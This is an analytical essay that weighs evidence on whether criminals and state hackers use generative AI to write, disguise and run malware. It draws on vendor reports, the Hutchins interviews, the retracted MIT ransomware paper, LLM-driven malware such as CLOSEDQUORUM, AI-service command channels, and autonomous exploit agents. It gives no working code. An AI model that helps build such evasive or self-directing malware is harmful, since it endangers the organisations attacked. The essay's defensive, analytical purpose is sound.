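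Attackers who used AI to disguise malware in real operations chose a simpler method. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that hackers linked to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Before sending them out, the attackers had a model fill both programs with harmless code to hide the malicious part. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times just to add harmless activity. In CANFAIL, the model also added comments identifying the unused blocks of code, which makes the disguise easy to spot for anyone who reads it.

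Malware that generates code as it runs also gives defenders something new to search for. A program that asks a model for code has to contain the request and the address of the AI service, or some means of getting them. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN, a tool from security researchers at Cisco Talos that looks for such traces in information about each file, without downloading or running the malware. This is close to the old signature method, and it works on malware whose malicious code may not exist yet. An attacker can presumably disguise the request too, but would need the same conventional tricks that the model was supposed to replace.

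Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) gives the broadest count of how such malware fares. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and searched for them on computers protected by Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 turned up, and all of them set off alerts. Most of the others were proofs of concept, security tests, or conventional malware with the name of an AI product attached. Unit 42 concluded that "the AI component does not evade detection".

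That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The data from customers' computers ends in June 2025, before CERT-UA reported LAMEHUG. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as generating code at run time. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware probably written with a model's help, and the rest included a fake recipe app and a known information stealer. The count therefore supports Hutchins on malware that people write with AI beforehand, but is barely relevant to CyberArk's design. Palo Alto Networks was also evaluating its own product.

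Sophos, another security company, described an attacker who was using AI to develop malware and test it against EDR products. This case may better show where the danger lies. Sophos noticed the attacker because an unfamiliar computer appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts from a folder named "test". People directed the work, and the AI sped it up. Such an attacker can change what the malware does as well as how its code looks, and keep trying until the product raises no alert. Hutchins's example of the number 2 does not cover this, because the behaviour in that example never changes.

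### Hiding in traffic to an AI service

HYAS's other idea, that a connection to a reputable AI company would not look suspicious, does not depend on polymorphism. In November 2025 Microsoft reported a backdoor called SesameOp, which it had found while investigating a real intrusion. SesameOp used OpenAI's service to pass the attackers' orders to the infected computer, but did not ask a model to write code. This supports HYAS's view that a trusted channel is valuable, though SentinelOne could fairly say that attackers had used Dropbox in the same way.

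CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos found with CAIRN and made public in September 2026, steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. It prompts four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to choose its next step from a fixed list, and follows the majority. The attacker doesn't need a command-and-control server, so defenders have none to find and block. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it can keep working without one of the four services, which makes it less fragile than the design Hutchins criticised.

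The models choose among actions that the malware's author has already built in, so security software that monitors behaviour has the same actions to detect as before. An unrecognised program that contacts four AI companies in turn also ought to stand out on most office computers. In 2023, Shimony suggested that defenders check which programs were contacting OpenAI, but this gets harder as companies install more software that does so legitimately.

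In the April 2026 interview published by Finch, Hutchins repeated his case against polymorphism almost unchanged. He called self-rewriting code "kind of a solved issue" and said that even rewriting it "a gazillion times per second" would have very little effect on behavioural detection. The evidence mostly supports him, but "solved" is too strong because a rewritten file can still get past most of the scanners on VirusTotal. His answer did not address hidden traffic, but his colleague Aaron Walton raised it when he described attackers who install an AI agent on a victim's computer and give it commands. Walton found such attacks "somewhat loud" and thought defenders could detect them, but he saw a risk that they would blend in at a company whose own staff use Claude.

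## Have criminals adopted AI-written malware?

Posts on hacking forums did not convince Hutchins that criminals had adopted AI-written malware. In his February 2023 MalwareTech essay, he called the evidence circular reporting, because security companies were quoting criminals who had heard the companies' own advertising. He gave the example of announcing that he had hidden a million dollars in a can of supermarket beans. People would look for the money and discuss the search online, and he could then cite their posts as evidence that it existed.

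He also doubted the claims because criminals didn't need the help. They could already get finished malware and pay a crypting service to disguise it. Both arguments give reason to distrust a particular kind of evidence, but neither rules out that some criminals were using ChatGPT.

### What criminals wrote on the forums

Hutchins sorted the people whose posts he had seen into three groups: sellers of access to ChatGPT, programmers showing off, and beginners whose code didn't work. Most of the code was in Python or PHP, which he thought impractical for malware on Windows.

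The examples Check Point collected in January 2023 only partly fit these categories. One forum user shared a Python program that copied common types of document and uploaded them to a server. The user seemed technically capable and was showing others what ChatGPT could do, as Hutchins would have expected. Another user posted a script that encrypted files, said it was their first, and confirmed that OpenAI's tool had helped. Check Point thought this user had limited technical skills, yet the script was more than a broken fragment. Check Point warned that someone could turn it into ransomware by fixing a few problems, though neither example came from an actual attack.

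Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, counted more than 1,500 references to ChatGPT on dark-web and closed forums at about the same time. Hutchins's objection is strongest against a count like this, because criminals who discuss a headline add to it whether or not they have written any malware.

In late 2023, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the criminal forums it studied, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period. Many of the posters were sceptical, and some suspected that the "criminal chatbots" on sale were scams. A second Sophos study of the forums, published in January 2025, found similar scepticism, although a few criminals had begun to use models for routine jobs such as spam. In the April 2026 interview that Finch published, Hutchins also dismissed WormGPT, the best known of these chatbots, saying that using it was "like trying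 to paint your house with a toothbrush".

The Sophos studies are good evidence that enthusiastic adopters were not common on the forums. They are weaker evidence about the criminals who matter most, because someone with a working method has little reason to describe it in public, and a state hacking group doesn't need to ask a forum for help.

### Buying instead of building

In September 2026, Hutchins extended his point about crypting services to criminal business in general. He described attackers as taking the easiest route that is good enough, which usually means paying for a service. They can rent malware, phishing kits and spam systems, hire developers, and buy access to a company's network from someone who has already broken in. He thought nearly all of this was cheaper than maintaining something built with AI. He also thought it was better, because models tend to produce average work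 while the best criminal services compete on quality.

This is a convincing reason for buyers not to build malware with AI, but the people who write the malware they rent may well use a model. For example, the British ransomware seller whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had used Claude to write much of the ready-made product that customers bought. If most criminals buy their malware, a lot of it could therefore be AI-written even if most buyers never use a chatbot.

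### Phishing, troll farms and scams

Hutchins made a similar argument about phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware. He asked ChatGPT for a phishing email and got a dull warning about a compromised account. He argued that a criminal could do better by copying the design of a genuine company email and changing the text. To write in another language, the criminal could use a free translation tool or pay a fluent speaker a small fee, and Hutchins saw little sense in asking a chatbot for a message that the sender could not read.

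He was probably right about the quality of a single email in early 2023, but he said little about scale. In the April 2026 interview, he said that larger phishing campaigns were "not hard to predict" once software could write the messages. His employer, Expel, went further in *The AI threat that's actually worth worrying about from Q1 2026*, which calls AI a "meaningful force multiplier" for social engineering, or manipulating people into giving attackers what they want. A Russian state-linked group automated much more than the writing. According to The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026), the group used AI to research and register web addresses, set up the servers, send the emails and watch for victims who fell for them. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the group's targets, including ministries and embassies.

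Hutchins did expect language models to be useful to criminal operations that depend on conversation. Troll farms and fake technical-support lines employ hundreds of people to talk to their targets, and a model could write some of the replies, provided it stayed cheaper than workers in poorer countries. Influence campaigns have since shown that models can do some of this writing. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described Russian and Iranian campaigns that used ChatGPT, and the Iranian one included mass commenting on social media. The comments seem to have attracted little attention, and the Russian campaign still employed local staff, so the model had not replaced the workers.

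### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

In 2025 researchers from MIT's Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, published a working paper that tied 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. If the figure had been right, it would have settled whether criminals had adopted AI-written malware. It circulated for months, partly because of MIT's name and, in Hutchins's view, because executives with AI security products to sell wanted it to be true.

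Hutchins found one of the worst errors near the beginning, where the researchers described WannaCry as powered by AI. He had taken WannaCry apart himself. It spread in 2017 through a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and needed no AI. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who follows ransomware groups, objected that the paper labelled almost every major group as an AI user without evidence. He also noticed that it included Emotet, a malware operation he said had not existed for years. MIT withdrew the paper in late 2025 after their criticism.

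In the April interview, Hutchins called the paper "outright fraud". Its errors make the 80% figure useless, but they do not prove that anyone intended to deceive. The episode supports his older complaint about circular reporting, because people repeated the figure for months without checking a claim about WannaCry that they could have found to be wrong in an encyclopedia.

### The malware that Hutchins judged AI-written

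Hutchins has published some of the best evidence against his own view. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes a hacking group that Expel calls HexagonalRodent and believes, with high confidence, works for the North Korean state. The group offers well-paid jobs to programmers who work on cryptocurrency projects, then sends them a coding test with malware hidden in it. A misconfigured server exposed the group's records, which listed 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets taken from 2,726 infected computers. The wallets recorded in the first three months of 2026 held up to $12 million. The actual losses are unknown, partly because hardware devices protected many of the wallets.

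Hutchins found signs of AI throughout the operation. The group had used it to build websites for fake companies and to make portraits of their imaginary executives. The small program that loads the group's main malware once contained long, formal comments and many emojis, which human programmers rarely type. Two newer tools, still in development, were written entirely by AI, which Hutchins could confirm because the group had accidentally leaked some of its prompts.

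The main malware, however, had been around for some time, and the group ran it through a commercial product that scrambles the code and removes comments, so Hutchins could not tell how it was first written. It would therefore be a mistake to credit AI-written code with the whole $12 million. OpenAI also described a smaller role for ChatGPT than the article might suggest. It told Expel that a few accounts had asked about subjects with legitimate uses, and called this "limited ChatGPT usage". But the group also used Cursor, an AI code editor that offers models from several companies, so OpenAI would have seen only part of its work.

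Hutchins ended the article with what he called a "self-refutation", though a partial one. He had thought that generative AI was unlikely to make malware development much easier, because models favour well-known techniques that security products already detect. HexagonalRodent mostly attacked people on their own computers, where it rarely had to face an EDR product, so it didn't need to be especially evasive. (He also wrote that most personal computers have no anti-malware product at all, which overlooks the one built into Windows.)

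Hutchins was surprised that the malware also got past leading EDR products when a few victims opened the coding test at work. The products raised alerts only after their vendors had added the address of the attackers' server. He suspected that the malware went undetected because it was written in Python and NodeJS, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Programs of both kinds are normal on a programmer's computer. In 2023 he had dismissed the code on hacking forums partly because it was in languages that malware authors rarely used. That rarity may have helped these attackers, but people had chosen the languages, and the advantage did not depend on AI.

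Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026) describes another group linked to North Korea that, like HexagonalRodent, targeted software developers. It used an AI-generated program to keep access to their computers. By early 2026, attackers were using AI-written malware against real victims, and the remaining dispute was about how common it was.

### Are AI-automated attacks "extremely rare"?

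Hutchins wrote in September 2026 that "AI-automated attacks are still extremely rare". This claim covers only attacks in which AI does the work of the human intruder, a much smaller category than attacks with some AI-written code. But he also wrote that most attackers were not adopting generative AI at all yet. That is hard to reconcile with the April interview, in which he said that most of what he saw daily was attackers "using AI to write their code a little bit faster".

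Hutchins questioned whether AI was already making attacks faster. CrowdStrike, a security company, measures how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they break into to another one, or to an account with more privileges. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes, and the fastest intruder took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike also reported an 89% increase in attacks by groups that use AI. Hutchins pointed out that the average had already been falling before ChatGPT came out, and that CrowdStrike had not shown that AI caused the drop since then. He thought attackers could have automated most of this work with a simple script years ago, but had not bothered because they were already succeeding.

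CrowdStrike's graph is weak evidence that the trend began before AI. It starts in 2021, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so only two of the five annual averages predate ChatGPT's release. Hutchins has a stronger case when he says that the graph cannot prove AI caused the later falls.

Hutchins used a cost estimate for Mythos Preview to explain why criminals would not bother with the best models. He estimated that each attempt in the AI Security Institute's test cost $2,500 to $12,500 for up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Because most attempts failed, each success cost over three times as much, enough to hire several people instead.

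Flyingpenguin agrees with Hutchins's practical advice to get basic defences right, but objects to how he argues for it. The blog accuses him of accepting CrowdStrike's times as "solid numbers" while rejecting the 89% figure from the same press release. This is only partly fair, because a company can time an intruder's movements fairly directly, while deciding that a group is "AI-enabled" takes more judgement. Hutchins therefore had some reason to trust the times more, although both numbers come from CrowdStrike's own customers and cases, and outsiders cannot check either.

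Hutchins bases his own view of adoption on more than ten years of studying criminals' servers and source code. Flyingpenguin thinks this is probably true but impossible to check, which is what Hutchins dislikes about security vendors' claims.

The blog's complaint about cost is that he priced a model no criminal could buy. It cites instead the open-weight models that AISLE tested, one of which cost eleven cents per million tokens. That price is more relevant to a criminal, but AISLE only had the models find a flaw, so there is still no estimate of what it would cost to have one take over a network.

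Flyingpenguin also names two cases that Hutchins left out: the amateur in Addis Ababa, and a Chinese state group that, according to Anthropic, used Claude against about thirty targets in 2025 and left 80 to 90% of the work to the model. Flyingpenguin questions the second case because nobody outside Anthropic had corroborated it. Even if that case is accurate, two cases would not disprove "extremely rare", but Hutchins should have addressed them.

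### What the companies reported in autumn 2026

Newer evidence is harder to reconcile with Hutchins's claim. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing a network's defences, against real organisations since at least August. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the targets included banks and government, healthcare and energy organisations. Three days after the FBI's warning, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an attacker's server running a system of several AI agents. The system compared web applications before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote code to exploit it and launched the attack. Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate this process without a human involved.

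Hutchins could reply that such attacks are still rare compared with the enormous number of ordinary ones, and neither the FBI's list of sectors nor Google's example includes a rate. Google also found that these tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That fits his view that AI attacks are mostly faster versions of old ones. But his September essay described an occasional "half-hearted attempt", and a federal warning covering half a dozen sectors suggests that attempts are more regular than that.

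Google has an unusually wide view of attackers' activity. According to CyberInsider, Google's September report drew on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business, on its tracking of known groups and on activity detected by its own platforms. In one case, an intruder used AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours. Google can therefore see some attackers asking Gemini for help and others at work inside a victim's network, but it usually cannot see what they ask a competitor's model or one running on their own computers. John Hultquist, Google's chief analyst, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers now use it "in some capacity". He presented this as an assumption, and it would include a criminal who only uses AI to translate emails. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject,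 and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the November findings together with its own AI defence product.

In its annual report for July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI had compressed the "security cycle from days to minutes". Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports the company's warning that attackers had gained the advantage over defenders. Microsoft can observe attacks on a vast number of customers, but it is harder for the company to tell whether a person or a model wrote the code. Speed alone is not enough to tell, because the fastest intruders CrowdStrike recorded before attackers used AI also moved quickly.

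AI companies, by contrast, can read what attackers ask their models to write but often cannot tell what happens to the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In some of them, Claude carried out parts of an attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so they are good evidence of what some attackers can do, but not of what most do. OpenAI's April reply to Expel is more informative about malware than its October report, which was about influence campaigns, but the reply concerned only one group.

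None of these reports gives the share of new malware that AI wrote, and it would be difficult to measure. Hutchins said in the April interview that in many cases he cannot tell whether AI wrote a piece of malware. Emojis and long comments can reveal AI's involvement in some languages, but compiling the code into a finished program removes them, and a careful criminal can delete them. Any count based on such traces will miss the criminals who delete them, who are probably also the more skilled ones.
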